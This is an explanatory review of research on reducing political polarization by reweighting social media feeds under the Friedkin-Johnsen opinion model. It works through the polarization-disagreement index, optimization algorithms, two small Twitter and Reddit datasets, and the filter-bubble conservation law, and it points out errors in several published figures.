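# Reducing polarization by reweighting recommendations: from ties between people to the outputs of AI systems

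## How a feed can be described as a network of weighted ties

Social media platforms use recommendation algorithms to choose which posts each user sees and in what order. These choices affect whose views reach whom, so researchers have asked since the late 2010s whether platforms could reduce political polarization by changing them. Most of their proposals leave friendships and follows alone and adjust how much people see of one another. AI systems now also rank, filter and rewrite posts, and answer questions directly. Do the same interventions work when a designer adjusts a model's output instead of a tie between two people? Answering this has to start with the theory, nearly all of which treats a feed as a network whose ties have strengths.

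### From posts to tie strengths

A platform cannot dictate whom its users befriend or follow, but it can curate what they see. For this reason, Rácz and Rigobon (2022), in *Towards Consensus*, study small changes to a network rather than wholesale rewiring. Suppose a user follows two accounts and the platform starts to show the first one's posts twice as often as the second's. If people's opinions move toward what they read, the first account now has more influence over the user's opinions, even though the user still follows the same two accounts.

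The edge weight, or tie strength, measures how much one person's opinions reach and influence another. Reweighting means changing these numbers without necessarily creating or deleting ties, and the planner is whoever can do this, usually the platform. *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks* (Chitra and Musco, 2019) calls the planner the network administrator and gives tuning a news feed algorithm as an example of what it does. *Rebalancing Social Feed to Minimize Polarization and Disagreement* (Cinus, Gionis and Bonchi, 2023) treats the weights as ranking scores, or as how often an account's posts appear in a feed. The paper keeps each user's total weight constant, so showing a user more of one account means showing them less of another.

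*Modeling the Impact of Timeline Algorithms on Opinion Dynamics Using Low-rank Updates* (Zhou, Garimella and colleagues, 2024) has the most explicit method for calculating the weight of a tie from a real feed. For each topic, it multiplies the topic's share of a user's timeline by the share of recommended posts on that topic that a given account wrote. Adding the results over all topics gives the share of the user's recommended posts that come from that account. If politics fills 40% of a timeline, and an account writes a tenth of the recommended political posts and none on other topics, that account supplies 4% of the user's recommended posts. Zhou and colleagues treat this share as the account's influence on the user.

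They also object that earlier proposals, including the one by Cinus and colleagues, edit weights in ways that don't correspond to anything a timeline algorithm does. The objection has some force, because a ranking algorithm scores individual posts, and how often an account appears over a month depends on many of those scores. A planner who wants a certain frequency still has to find a scoring rule that produces it.

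The other weakness is the step from exposure to influence, because platforms can count exposure but the influence is assumed. De, Bhattacharya and colleagues, in *Learning a Linear Influence Model from Transient Opinion Dynamics*, instead estimated influence from sequences of expressed opinions. They allowed it to be negative, since someone who learns that a friend's taste in films is the opposite of their own may move away from the friend's opinion. Papers on reducing polarization almost always use weights that are zero or positive, which rules out negative influence.

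### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

Once a feed is described as a set of weights, we need a rule for how those weights affect people's opinions. The usual choice is a model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. It extends an older model by Morris DeGroot, in which people repeatedly average the opinions of their contacts. In a connected network, DeGroot's rule ends in complete agreement, so it is poorly suited to studying polarization. In Friedkin and Johnsen's model, each person is also influenced by a fixed opinion of their own, so disagreement can persist.

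Each person *i* has an innate opinion sᵢ, the fixed opinion they would hold without social influence, and an expressed opinion zᵢ, which moves. Both are single numbers, on a scale from 0 to 1 in some papers and from −1 to 1 in others. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field, list many other formats, among them yes/no choices, eleven-point survey scales and positions on several topics at once. The single number keeps the mathematics simple and restricts the model to issues with two poles. At every step each person replaces their expressed opinion with a weighted average:

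zᵢ ← (sᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zⱼ) / (1 + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight of the tie between *i* and *j*, and the sum runs over *i*'s contacts. The innate opinion has weight 1, so a contact whose tie has weight 1 counts as much as the person's own innate opinion. Chitra and Musco point out that, equivalently, the new opinion minimizes the person's total discomfort, defined as the squared distance from their innate opinion plus the weighted squared distances from their contacts' opinions.

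Repeating the step brings the opinions to rest. At that point nobody's average differs from the opinion they already express, and rearranging the rule gives, for every person,

zᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (zᵢ − zⱼ) = sᵢ

The sum is the total pull on person *i*: the gap to each contact times the strength of the tie. A matrix called the Laplacian, L, stores what is needed to compute all these pulls at once. Its diagonal records each person's total tie strength, and the entry for any two people is minus the weight of the tie between them. Multiplying L by the list of opinions z yields everyone's pull. The whole set of equations is then (I + L) z = s, where I is the identity matrix, and its solution is

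z = (I + L)⁻¹ s

When the weights are symmetric and nonnegative, I + L is invertible, so the innate opinions and the weights determine exactly one resting point. This is most of the model's appeal, because a planner who changes L can compute the new opinions without simulating conversations.

The rule is convenient, but it assumes that people only ever move toward their contacts. Rácz and Rigobon acknowledge this and add that the experimental evidence for such attraction is inconclusive, with some studies finding that contact with opponents hardens views. They also show that under this rule expressed opinions are never more spread out than innate ones, so social influence can only moderate opinions. When a theoretical paper using this rule reports that a feed raised polarization, the feed did so by removing moderation that other ties had been supplying.

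*Countering Election Sway* (2025) uses a richer version of the model, in which people differ in how susceptible they are to persuasion. Cinus and colleagues treat susceptibility as part of a person's character, which the planner can't change, and adjust only the ties.

### Polarization and disagreement among three people

Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis (2017), in *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks*, set out the two quantities that later papers keep returning to. Opinion polarization is the spread of expressed opinions around their average z̄, measured as the sum of squared deviations:

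P = Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)²

Disagreement is the squared difference in opinion across each tie, weighted by tie strength and summed over all ties:

D = Σ wᵢⱼ (zᵢ − zⱼ)², counting each tie once

P does not depend on who knows whom. D counts only differences between people who are in contact, so two hostile camps with no ties between them can have a D of zero. Both are sums, so they grow with the size of the network, and both depend on the scale used for opinions. The same set of opinions has four times the polarization on a scale from −1 to 1 as on a scale from 0 to 1, so comparing raw figures across papers is risky.

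Musco and colleagues illustrate the tension between polarization and disagreement with three people whose innate opinions are 0, 0 and 1. A recommender can add one tie of weight 1. If it joins persons 1 and 2, who already agree, the expressed opinions stay at 0, 0 and 1. Their average is 1/3, so polarization is 1/9 + 1/9 + 4/9 ≈ 0.667. Disagreement is 0 because the only tie connects two people with the same opinion.

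Now join persons 1 and 3 instead. Person 1 moves to halfway between 0 and person 3's opinion, and person 3 to halfway between 1 and person 1's. After one step both are at 0.5. Each then feels the tug of their own innate opinion again, and they go to 0.25 and 0.75, then to 0.375 and 0.625, and so on in shrinking swings until they settle at 1/3 and 2/3. Person 2, who has no ties, stays at 0. Polarization has fallen to 0.222, and disagreement has risen to 0.111. (The paper's summary table swaps these last two figures. Its running text has them right.)

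The same arithmetic shows what reweighting does to a tie that already exists:

| Tie | Expressed opinions | Polarization | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons 1 and 2, weight 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.667 | 0 |
| Persons 1 and 3, weight 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.111 |
| Persons 1 and 3, weight 2 | 0.4, 0, 0.6 | 0.187 | 0.080 |

Doubling the weight improves both measures, but far less than creating the tie did. However strong the tie becomes, polarization cannot drop below 0.167, because person 2 is still alone at 0.

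In all three rows the average opinion is 1/3, the same as the innate average. This holds for any network with symmetric ties because every column of L sums to zero, so adding up the equations in (I + L) z = s gives Σ zᵢ = Σ sᵢ. Each tie shifts the opinions at its two ends by equal and opposite amounts. A planner in a symmetric network can therefore bring opinions closer together or let them spread, but cannot move the average toward one side.

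Follower networks are not symmetric, so the average opinion is no longer guaranteed to stay the same. Suppose persons 1 and 2 both follow person 3, and person 3 follows only person 1, each with weight 1. If their opinions start at 0, 0 and 1, they settle at 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. The average rises from 0.333 to 0.444 because person 3 has the largest audience. Cinus and colleagues rightly say that influence between two users is generally stronger in one direction. But they carry over from the symmetric case the claim that the average stays the same, and they use it to simplify their formula for polarization. The average changes in the example above even though it meets their condition that each user's incoming weights add up to 1. Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by making their weights symmetric. They add each account's influence on its readers back in as the readers' influence on the account,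 on the grounds that people want to write what their audience likes. It is doubtful that this fairly describes a celebrity with a million followers.

The difference matters politically, since a planner who can shift the average opinion can move a population toward one side as well as reduce polarization. In a separate line of work, *Robust Opinion Maximization* (Theologis, Terzi and Pitoura, 2026) uses the same model to study how to push a population's average expressed opinion as high as possible.

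All of this concerns opinion polarization, the distance between people's positions on an issue. Affective polarization is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party from 0 to 100. Someone who gives their own party 85 and the other 25 has a gap of 60 points. The two kinds of polarization can differ, as when voters with moderate views on policy detest the other side. The field experiments on real platforms measure affective polarization, but the Friedkin-Johnsen model has no variable for it. A predicted drop in P therefore concerns positions, and applying it to how people feel toward each other requires a further assumption.

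### Two datasets of about 550 people

Much of the theory rests on two small networks that De and colleagues assembled for their study of influence. The Twitter network comes from the Delhi state election of 2013. They started with about 905,000 tweets from 201,000 users, collected using party and election hashtags from December 9 to 15, the week after the results. They dropped accounts that looked like companies, bots or spammers and kept a connected group of 548 people who had each posted more than 20 tweets. For Reddit, they took posts to the politics forum from the second half of 2012 and kept 556 users with more than 20 submissions each.

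A tie means something different in the Twitter and Reddit data. For Twitter, De and colleagues used the record of who follows whom. Reddit has no such record, so they joined two users if both had posted in the same two forums other than politics, though those users may never have read each other's posts. The reported number of ties also varies between papers. De and colleagues list 5,271 for Twitter and 94,312 for Reddit, while Musco and colleagues, using the same data, list 3,638 and 8,969. Later papers repeat the smaller figures.

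The opinions come from software that scores emotional tone. For Twitter, it compared the proportions of positive and negative words in each user's tweets, hour by hour. For Reddit, it subtracted a negative-emotion score from a positive one. Cheerful supporters of rival parties get similar scores, so the scores don't measure political position. The model also allows for only two poles, while the Delhi election had three major parties.

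These scores measure expressed opinions, but the model also requires innate ones. Chitra and Musco estimated these by working backwards from the expressed opinions. They averaged each user's scores, treated the result as the resting point z, and computed s = (I + L) z, clipping values to the range from −1 to 1. They call the result a "rough estimate", and it depends on several assumptions that the data cannot confirm.

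Inferring innate opinions this way assumes that expressed opinions had settled. De and colleagues built their method to avoid this assumption, arguing that opinions keep changing as new information arrives. The assumption is hard to defend for the week after a close election. The calculation also assumes that the model is true. Because I + L has an inverse, some list of innate opinions would perfectly explain any list of expressed opinions, so the calculation would have produced an answer even if the model were wrong. It also magnifies errors. The average Reddit user in the smaller version of the network has about 32 ties. With weights of 1, an error of 0.05 in such a user's own tone score shifts the inferred innate opinion by about 1.7, on a scale only 2 units long.

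It may be possible to infer people's true opinions from the ones they express under some conditions. In *Inference in Opinion Dynamics under Social Pressure*, Jadbabaie, Makur and colleagues (2021) analyze a different model, in which people declare opinions they do not hold in order to fit in. They prove that an observer can recover the true opinions as long as there is no large majority, but only for a network where everyone is connected to everyone else. Theologis and colleagues call the usual assumption of full knowledge unrealistic and plan for the worst case within a range of possible innate opinions.

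The scale of the weights affects how far opinions in these networks can differ. With 32 ties of weight 1, a person's innate opinion makes up about 3% of each update and their contacts' opinions make up the rest, so near-consensus is almost guaranteed. Rácz and Rigobon report a starting polarization of 0.1664 for the Twitter network and 0.0053 for Reddit, with opinions between 0 and 1. These figures are totals over all users, and the typical user is about 0.017 from the average on Twitter and 0.003 on Reddit. Cinus and colleagues scale each user's incoming weights to add up to 1, so the innate opinion makes up half of each update and people can differ far more. Nobody has established which scale is more realistic. When polarization starts as low as Reddit's, even a tenfold or hundredfold change can mean very little change in anyone's opinion.

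Zhou and colleagues have since released a network of 27,058 X accounts with opinion data, nearly 50 times larger than either of the old ones. The earlier intervention studies also have a deeper limit that a larger network does not remove. As *Sublinear-Time Opinion Estimation in the Friedkin--Johnsen Model* (2024) notes, their experiments are simulations of the model. The ties and tone scores come from real users, but the update rule determines the response to a changed feed.

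## Choosing tie weights to minimize polarization and disagreement

In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a planner who knows everyone's innate opinion can work out the best tie weights, which depend on the planner's goal and on which weights the planner may change. Musco and colleagues minimized the sum of polarization and disagreement, and let the planner put a tie between any two people as long as all the weights added up to a fixed total. Cinus and colleagues kept the same goal but let the planner adjust only how much each user sees of the accounts they already follow.

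### The polarization-disagreement index

Musco and colleagues call the sum P + D the polarization-disagreement index. A planner who minimized disagreement alone could bring it to zero by connecting only people who already agree. Including polarization in the index penalizes that solution.

The sum also simplifies in a way that neither part does alone. Let s now stand for innate opinions with their average subtracted. In a network with two-way ties, the expressed opinions z = (I + L)⁻¹s then also average zero. Writing s′ for s laid out as a row, the two quantities are

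P = s′(I + L)⁻¹(I + L)⁻¹s

D = s′(I + L)⁻¹L(I + L)⁻¹s

The only difference is the L in the middle of the second line. Adding the lines puts I + L there, which cancels one of the inverses:

P + D = s′(I + L)⁻¹s

Since (I + L)⁻¹s is z, the index equals each person's innate deviation from the average multiplied by their expressed deviation, summed over everyone. In the earlier example with innate opinions of 0, 0 and 1 and a tie between persons 1 and 3, this gives 0 + 1/9 + 2/9 = 1/3, which matches 0.222 + 0.111.

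This form makes the index a convex function of the tie weights, so averaging the weights of two networks never gives an index higher than the average of their two indices. The single-number version is 1/(1 + x), whose curve lies below any straight line drawn between two of its points, and the same holds for the matrix (I + L)⁻¹. Because the index is convex, any local minimum is also a global minimum, and an algorithm that keeps making small improvements will approach the best possible network from any starting network.

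Musco and colleagues also derive how the index responds to a change in one tie's weight. Adding a little weight between persons *i* and *j* lowers the index at the rate (zᵢ − zⱼ)², the squared gap between their expressed opinions. With a fixed total, the planner should therefore move weight from ties between people with similar opinions to ties between people whose opinions differ widely. In the three-person example, a planner with one unit of weight minimizes the index by splitting it equally between ties 1–3 and 2–3. Opinions settle at 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the index falls to 0.267, compared with 0.333 when the whole unit goes to just one of them.

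This process can only stop when every tie in use connects people whose expressed opinions are equally far apart, and no other pair is further apart. So in the exact optimum, ties run only between people at the top of the range of expressed opinions and people at the bottom. Musco and colleagues checked whether their computed networks split into two blocks like this and found something closer to random mixing. Their solver must have stopped short of the exact optimum, because its Reddit network has 103,050 ties among 556 people, and dividing that many people into two blocks allows at most 77,284 ties between the blocks.

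The planner doesn't need most of those ties, which would make the network unwieldy. Musco and colleagues proved that for any small margin ε, a network with on the order of n/ε² ties comes within a factor of about 1 + ε of the optimum, where n is the number of people. They used a known method called spectral sparsification, which keeps a random selection of ties, favoring those that few other routes could replace, and raises their weights. Total disagreement then stays almost the same for any list of opinions, and the index barely changes. On Reddit, the method cut the 103,050 ties to 7,521, fewer than the original network had, and the index stayed the same to four decimal places.

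### The 60,000-fold reduction on Reddit

The most striking number in the paper is a reduction of roughly 60,000-fold on the Reddit network, from 138.02 to 0.0022. (The running text gives the starting value as 199.84, which is the Twitter figure.)

The starting value can't be right if the index is defined as above. The index can't exceed the sum of the innate opinions' squared deviations from their mean, because social influence only brings people closer together. *Adversaries with Limited Information in the Friedkin--Johnsen Model* (2023), which uses the same two datasets, lists a standard deviation of 0.042 for the innate opinions in Reddit. With 556 people, the index can be at most 556 × 0.042², or about 0.98.

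The most likely explanation is that the "before" figure was calculated from opinions that were not centered by subtracting their average. This omission adds 556 × 0.498² ≈ 138, almost exactly the published value. For Twitter, the same mistake would add about 199, and the published starting value is 199.84. The "after" figure for Reddit must come from centered opinions, because no choice of ties could bring the uncentered version below about 138. If this is correct and 0.0022 is accurate, the true reduction on Reddit is at most about 450-fold. The optimized value for Twitter, 30.113, fits neither calculation, because it is far above the centered maximum of about 3.5 and far below the uncentered minimum of about 199.

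Even a correct ratio would not be very informative, because expressed opinions on Reddit were already nearly identical in Rácz and Rigobon's calculations. The ratio can also grow without limit, since the index of any connected network approaches zero as the total weight grows. A planner allowed to use more total weight could therefore report a million-fold reduction without moving anyone's expressed opinion by more than a trivial amount. It would be more useful to report how much the typical distance from the average opinion fell, in units of the opinion scale.

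### What the sum rewards, and who could carry it out

Rácz and Rigobon object to the index. Polarization is a sum over people and disagreement is a sum over ties, so disagreement dominates the total in a dense network. In the model, if the network is well mixed and each person's tie weights add up to d, disagreement is about d times polarization. At Reddit's average of 32 ties per person, a planner who minimized the total would mostly be minimizing disagreement.

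One remedy is to rescale disagreement so that it grows at the same rate as polarization. *Network disruption* (2020), a study of how an adversary could stir up conflict, does this by multiplying disagreement by the number of people divided by the number of ties. On Reddit this would cut the weight of disagreement to about 6% of its former value. But Musco and colleagues proved that disagreement alone is not convex and reported that counterexamples are easy to find for other unequal weightings, so a planner who rescales loses the guarantee of finding the best network. The two are weighted equally because that makes the problem solvable, and it is hard to see why one unit of disagreement should be exactly as bad as one unit of polarization.

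Adding weight to a tie never raises the sum of polarization and disagreement, but Rácz and Rigobon show with a three-person example that it can raise polarization. They therefore minimize polarization alone, although that problem is harder to solve.

The other problem is practical. Musco and colleagues use only the total weight of the existing network, so their solution amounts to discarding everyone's ties and building the network again. Rácz and Rigobon note that users "may be upset" if a platform did this. The solution also assigns ties based entirely on people's opinions, regardless of why they follow each other, so it could replace someone's tie to their sister with one to a stranger who has opposite politics.

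Later proposals start from existing ties. Yi and Patterson (2019), in *Disagreement and Polarization in Two-Party Social Networks*, fix the list of ties and let the planner set each weight between a lower and an upper bound, subject to a cap on the total. The planner cannot add ties and, if the lower bound is above zero, cannot remove them either. The planner could still move a lot of weight from one user's feed to another's, which is hard to interpret when each person has limited time to read.

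### Reweighting only the accounts a user follows

Cinus and colleagues deal with this by giving every user a fixed total. Let aᵢⱼ be the weight of account *j* in user *i*'s feed. The planner may choose any weights that meet three conditions:

- No weight is negative.
- If user *i* doesn't follow account *j*, aᵢⱼ stays at zero.
- The weights in each user's feed add up to 1, as they did before.

Cinus and colleagues say the fixed total preserves each user's engagement. This is optimistic, since a fixed total keeps the amount of exposure constant but doesn't ensure that people like what they see. The conditions also allow a weight of zero, so a user could follow an account and never see its posts.

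These conditions are easy to optimize under, because a blend of two permitted feeds is also permitted. One-way ties make optimization harder. With two-way ties, the matrix that determines the resting opinions also appears in the formula for disagreement, so polarization and disagreement combine into a simple expression. With one-way ties, disagreement also depends on how much attention each account receives from its readers. This leaves an extra term, so the objective may not be convex. The planner may then settle on weights that no small change can improve, even though very different weights would be better.

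Cinus and colleagues search for good weights with projected gradient descent, a method that alternates between improving the weights and making them obey the rules again:

1. Start from the current weights and solve for the opinions they lead to. The algorithm solves systems of linear equations for this, which is much faster than inverting a large matrix.
2. For every existing tie, calculate how much the objective would change if its weight rose slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient.
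3. Change every weight by a small amount in the direction that lowers the objective.
4. Set negative weights and weights on nonexistent ties to zero, then divide each user's weights by their sum so that they again add up to 1.
5. If the planner wants a gentler intervention, mix the result with the original weights.
6. Repeat until the improvement becomes negligible.

Suppose a user follows three accounts and step 3 leaves them with weights of 0.6, −0.1 and 0.6. Step 4 turns these into 0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the second account disappears from the feed. The paper describes this step as finding the closest permitted weights. Dividing by the sum always produces permitted weights, but they aren't necessarily the closest.

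Two of the test networks combine real ties with opinions that a text classifier estimated from tweets. One covers 7,281 users in the Brexit debate and the other 10,829 users in an Italian debate over vaccination. The ties record who retweeted whom, as a proxy for who follows whom. As in earlier work, Cinus and colleagues inferred innate opinions by running the model backwards. They compared their algorithm with three simple rules, which respectively gave more weight to accounts with neutral views, accounts with opposing views and popular accounts.

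| Change in the objective | Brexit | Vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized weights | −28% | −30% |
| More from neutral accounts | −19% | −23% |
| More from opposing accounts | −20% | +4% |
| More from popular accounts | +2% | about 0% |

The neutral rule did well for a rule that a platform could apply with only a rough estimate of each account's position and no model of how opinions spread. The opposing rule helped in one debate and backfired in the other, even though the model assumes that people always move toward what they read. This may be because the rule puts the most weight on ties with the widest gaps in opinion, which adds disagreement on those ties faster than it reduces polarization.

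Cinus and colleagues also report reductions of about 80%, but these compare the final result with the innate opinions, before any social influence. Most of that drop would have happened without reweighting. In the Brexit network, ordinary averaging under the original weights produces a reduction of about 75%, and the optimized weights raise it to 82%. The 28% figure measures the planner's effect because it compares the result under the optimized weights with the result under the original ones.

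The algorithm can handle large networks. On a Flickr network of 2.1 million users and 31 million ties, with artificial opinions, it took about an hour and lowered the objective by 19% or 34%, depending on how polarized the opinions were initially. Allowing the two directions of a tie to have different weights also seems to help. On small networks with two-way ties, the algorithm beat a solver restricted to symmetric weights in ten of twelve comparisons.

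### How one-way reweighting moves the average

One-way ties can move the average opinion, as the earlier example with three followers showed. Cinus and colleagues overlook this when they simplify their objective. They center the innate opinions on zero, assume the average expressed opinion is also zero, and calculate polarization as the sum of squared expressed opinions.

Adding up the model's equations for all users shows what happens instead. Let cⱼ be account *j*'s total audience, meaning the sum of its weights in everyone's feeds. Then

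Σ zᵢ − Σ sᵢ = Σ (cⱼ − 1) zⱼ

The left side is the total shift from innate to expressed opinions. The average does not change if every account has an audience of 1, or if the terms on the right cancel. Otherwise, accounts with large audiences pull the average toward their own position. The planner's conditions fix how much each user reads but not how large an audience each account gets. A planner can therefore move the network's average opinion by giving accounts on one side of an issue a larger share of many feeds, without adding a tie or lengthening anyone's feed.

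The sum of squared expressed opinions equals the true polarization plus n times the square of the average. So the formula that the algorithm minimizes is

P + D + n × (average expressed opinion)²

The last term penalizes moving the average away from its innate value of zero, so the mistake happens to discourage the planner from pushing everyone to one side.

The three-person networks that Cinus and colleagues use to argue against convexity illustrate this. The innate opinions are 1, 0 and −1. In network A, person 1 reads only person 2, person 2 gives two thirds of their attention to person 1 and one third to person 3, and person 3 reads only person 1. In network B, person 2 reverses those proportions and person 3 reads only person 2. The third network averages the weights of the other two, so a planner could turn it into A or B just by reweighting.

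| Network | Average expressed opinion | P + D | The paper's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.175 | 0.794 | 0.886 |
| B | −0.074 | 0.872 | 0.889 |
| Average of A and B | 0.067 | 0.835 | 0.848 |

Switching from the averaged network to A would reduce the true sum of polarization and disagreement. It would also move the average opinion from 0.067 to 0.175, toward person 1, whose audience would grow. The paper's formula gives A a worse score than the averaged network, so a planner using it would keep the averaged network. But the penalty is only one of three terms in the formula, and a large enough fall in disagreement could still outweigh it.

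If P + D were convex, the averaged network would score no higher than the mean of A's and B's scores. With the true P + D, it scores 0.835 and the mean is 0.833, so convexity fails, though narrowly. The paper reports 0.87 and 0.84 for its own formula, but the formula actually gives 0.848 and 0.888, so the example doesn't show that the formula is non-convex.

The 28% and 30% reductions are therefore in a total with three parts, and we can't tell from them how far the average moved on Brexit or vaccination. Correcting the formula would be easy, but it would remove the penalty on shifting the average. A platform that wanted to reduce polarization without taking sides would then have to add an explicit limit on that shift.

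### Changing the mix of topics

Zhou and colleagues doubt that a timeline algorithm could apply optimized weights for pairs of accounts, so they have the planner adjust each user's mix of topics instead. Recommendations add a second layer of influence to the existing ties between users. In the main experiments, this layer raised the total tie weight by 10%, and the planner could change each topic's share of a user's timeline by up to ten percentage points. Each account's share of a topic's recommended content stayed the same.

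This approach also makes the calculation manageable. In the larger of Zhou and colleagues' two X networks, with 27,058 users, recommendations create some influence between about a third of all possible pairs, too many to handle one by one. But two tables determine all of this influence, one linking users to 100 topics and the other linking topics to accounts. This structure, which mathematicians call low-rank, lets them compute opinions without listing the pairs. Their method handled networks with millions of users, while a general-purpose solver ran out of memory on networks of more than 500. *Sublinear-Time Opinion Estimation in the Friedkin--Johnsen Model* presents a way to estimate opinions without even reading the whole network.

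Zhou and colleagues make all influence symmetric, so the index is convex again and their algorithm converges to the best permitted mix of topics. They leave networks with one-way influence to future work.

The index fell by 6.6% in the larger X network and by 3.8% in a smaller one with 1,011 users. These gains are smaller than the 28% and 30% that Cinus and colleagues got from reweighting accounts, but the comparison is loose because the planner had less freedom here. The inputs are also approximate, because researchers outside X can't see what it shows its users. Zhou and colleagues instead estimated interests from hashtags and influence from retweets.

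Zhou and colleagues' algorithm promoted topics whose most influential accounts leaned strongly to one side and demoted those whose accounts were close to the middle. This is the opposite of the example they give when introducing the method, in which a user sees less of a highly polarizing topic and more of a milder one. The topics the algorithm promoted most were political, although it had no information about what any topic was. When Zhou and colleagues forbade changes to political topics, the reduction in the index for the larger network shrank from 6.6% to 2.3%. A simple rule that favored uncontroversial topics achieved a reduction of only 0.3%.

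This follows from the model's central assumption that people always move toward what they read. Under that assumption, the quickest way to bring two camps together is to show each more of the other's political posts. But if such posts harden some readers' views, the same timelines could increase polarization, and no calculation within the model would reveal it.

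## A recommender that reduces disagreement and raises polarization

The planners described so far all tried to reduce polarization. A commercial platform mostly wants people to keep using it, and one way to achieve that is to show them posts they agree with. *Analyzing the Impact of Filter Bubbles on Social Network Polarization* (Chitra and Musco, 2020) examines how such a platform would affect opinions in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. It starts from Eli Pariser's theory of the "filter bubble", which holds that personalized feeds surround people with views like their own. Its planner, the network administrator, tries to lower disagreement and ignores polarization.

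Low disagreement is used here as a proxy for engagement, on the assumption that people use a platform more when it shows them views close to their own. The proxy is rough because people also react to posts that make them angry.

### How the administrator and the users take turns

At the start, everyone expresses their innate opinion. Each round then has two steps:

1. The users' opinions settle at the resting point for the current weights.
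2. The administrator treats these opinions as fixed and chooses the weights that minimize disagreement.

The rounds continue until nothing changes. In step 2 the administrator doesn't anticipate that the new weights will change opinions, and this matters a great deal.

Without constraints, an administrator would delete every tie, because an empty network has no disagreement. Chitra and Musco therefore keep each person's total tie weight at its original value. They also limit the overall change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the weights, to at most a fraction ε of the square root of the sum of the squared original weights.

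Chitra and Musco describe ε loosely as the share of edge weight that changes, but the limit applies to squared changes, so the share that can change depends on how the changes are distributed. If all ties start with equal weight, ε = 0.5 lets the administrator raise or lower the weight of every tie by half. Alternatively, the administrator could delete an eighth of all ties and replace each with a new one of the same weight, or delete almost a quarter and spread the freed weight thinly over many pairs.

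### The conservation law

Chitra and Musco expected polarization to rise because of an identity that they credit to Xi Chen, Jefrey Lijffijt and Tijl De Bie. It involves a third quantity, internal conflict, which is the squared distance between a person's expressed and innate opinions, summed over everyone. At the resting point,

P + 2D + internal conflict = Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)²

where s̄ is the average innate opinion. The right side depends only on innate opinions, so no choice of weights can change it.

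The law follows from the model's basic equation, which is s = z + Lz when opinions are centered on zero. Squaring both sides and summing over people gives three terms on the right. The first is the sum of squares of z, which is polarization. The second is 2z′Lz, which is twice the disagreement. The third is the sum of squares of Lz, which is internal conflict because Lz = s − z. In the earlier example with innate opinions of 0, 0 and 1 and a tie between persons 1 and 3, the terms are 0.222, 2 × 0.111 and 0.222, which add up to the innate total of 0.667.

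If disagreement falls by 1, polarization and internal conflict must together rise by 2. But people surrounded by like-minded contacts have less reason to depart from their innate opinions, so internal conflict tends to fall too. When it does, polarization must rise by more than 2.

Chitra and Musco put the argument more strongly, writing that users' resting opinions maximize polarization plus disagreement (P + D), so an administrator who reduces disagreement should raise polarization. The claim that resting opinions maximize the sum is wrong, because the law holds only at rest. In the three-person example, P + D is 0.333 at rest but would be 1.667 if everyone kept expressing their innate opinion.

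A sound version of the argument starts from the sum of disagreement and internal conflict. Users minimize this sum by averaging, and the administrator lowers its disagreement part, so the sum can only fall from one round to the next. By the conservation law, P + D equals a constant minus this sum, so P + D can only rise. An administrator who tries to minimize disagreement therefore raises the polarization-disagreement index, which earlier planners tried to minimize. The law does not determine how the increase is split between polarization and disagreement.

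### A 700-fold rise from almost nothing

On the two small networks from Reddit and Twitter, the increase that Chitra and Musco emphasize is almost entirely in polarization. At ε = 0.5, polarization rose about 700-fold on Reddit and about 60-fold on Twitter. On Reddit, disagreement also rose for every ε below 0.7, even though the administrator was trying to reduce it.

Ratios this large are possible only because the users started out almost unanimous. On Chitra and Musco's opinion scale from −1 to 1, the polarization of the 556 Reddit users can't exceed 556. To rise 700-fold, it must have started below 0.8, which means the typical Reddit user was within 0.04 of the average opinion. By the same reasoning, the typical Twitter user started within 0.13 of the average.

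Polarization is also a squared measure, so a 700-fold increase on Reddit means a 26-fold increase in the typical distance from the average opinion, and a 60-fold increase on Twitter means an 8-fold one. Other calculations for these networks imply that this distance starts at about 0.006 on Reddit and 0.035 on Twitter, on a scale from −1 to 1, so it would grow to about 0.16 and 0.27. People would notice differences of that size, but opinions would still be far from splitting into two camps at −1 and 1.

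Even these end points are doubtful. Innate opinions limit how high polarization can go, and those listed in *Adversaries with Limited Information in the Friedkin–Johnsen Model* would allow a rise of only about 185-fold on Reddit and 21-fold on Twitter. Chitra and Musco's innate opinions must have been more spread out relative to the expressed ones. Their method of inferring innate opinions magnifies errors in the tone scores, so some of the increase in polarization that the administrator caused may have been measurement noise.

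### Fragile consensus

To explain why small changes have such large effects, Chitra and Musco analyze a network of two groups with *n* people each. Everyone in one group has an innate opinion of 1 and everyone in the other −1. Two people in different groups have a tie with probability *q*, so each person has *nq* cross-group ties on average. Polarization is then

P = 2n / (2nq + 1)²

The formula comes from a short calculation. By symmetry, everyone in the first group expresses some opinion z and everyone in the second expresses −z. Ties within a group have no effect because the people they connect already express the same opinion. Each person has *nq* ties to the other group, each with an opinion gap of 2z, so the resting condition is z + 2nq × z = 1, which gives z = 1/(2nq + 1). Summing z² over all 2n people gives P. The formula is exact for a network with average connections throughout.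 For large random networks, Chitra and Musco prove that it holds up to a constant factor with at least 97% probability, provided the groups are internally well connected.

The two groups can be close to consensus even when losing a few of the ties between them would divide them. Chitra and Musco call this fragile consensus. The table shows it for two groups of 500, along with the other terms of the conservation law.

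| Cross-group ties per person | Polarization | Disagreement | Internal conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 45 | 907 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 83 | 826 |
| 1 | 111 | 222 | 444 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 0.1 | 694 | 139 | 28 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Disagreement rises and then falls as cross-group ties are removed. Bhalla, Lechowicz and Musco (2023) derived this pattern in *Local Edge Dynamics and Opinion Polarization* and found that disagreement peaks at half a cross-group tie per person. Until then, each cut removes one disagreement but adds more by widening the gap across all the remaining ties. An administrator who starts from ten cross-group ties per person has to reduce them to one for every forty people before disagreement falls below its original level.

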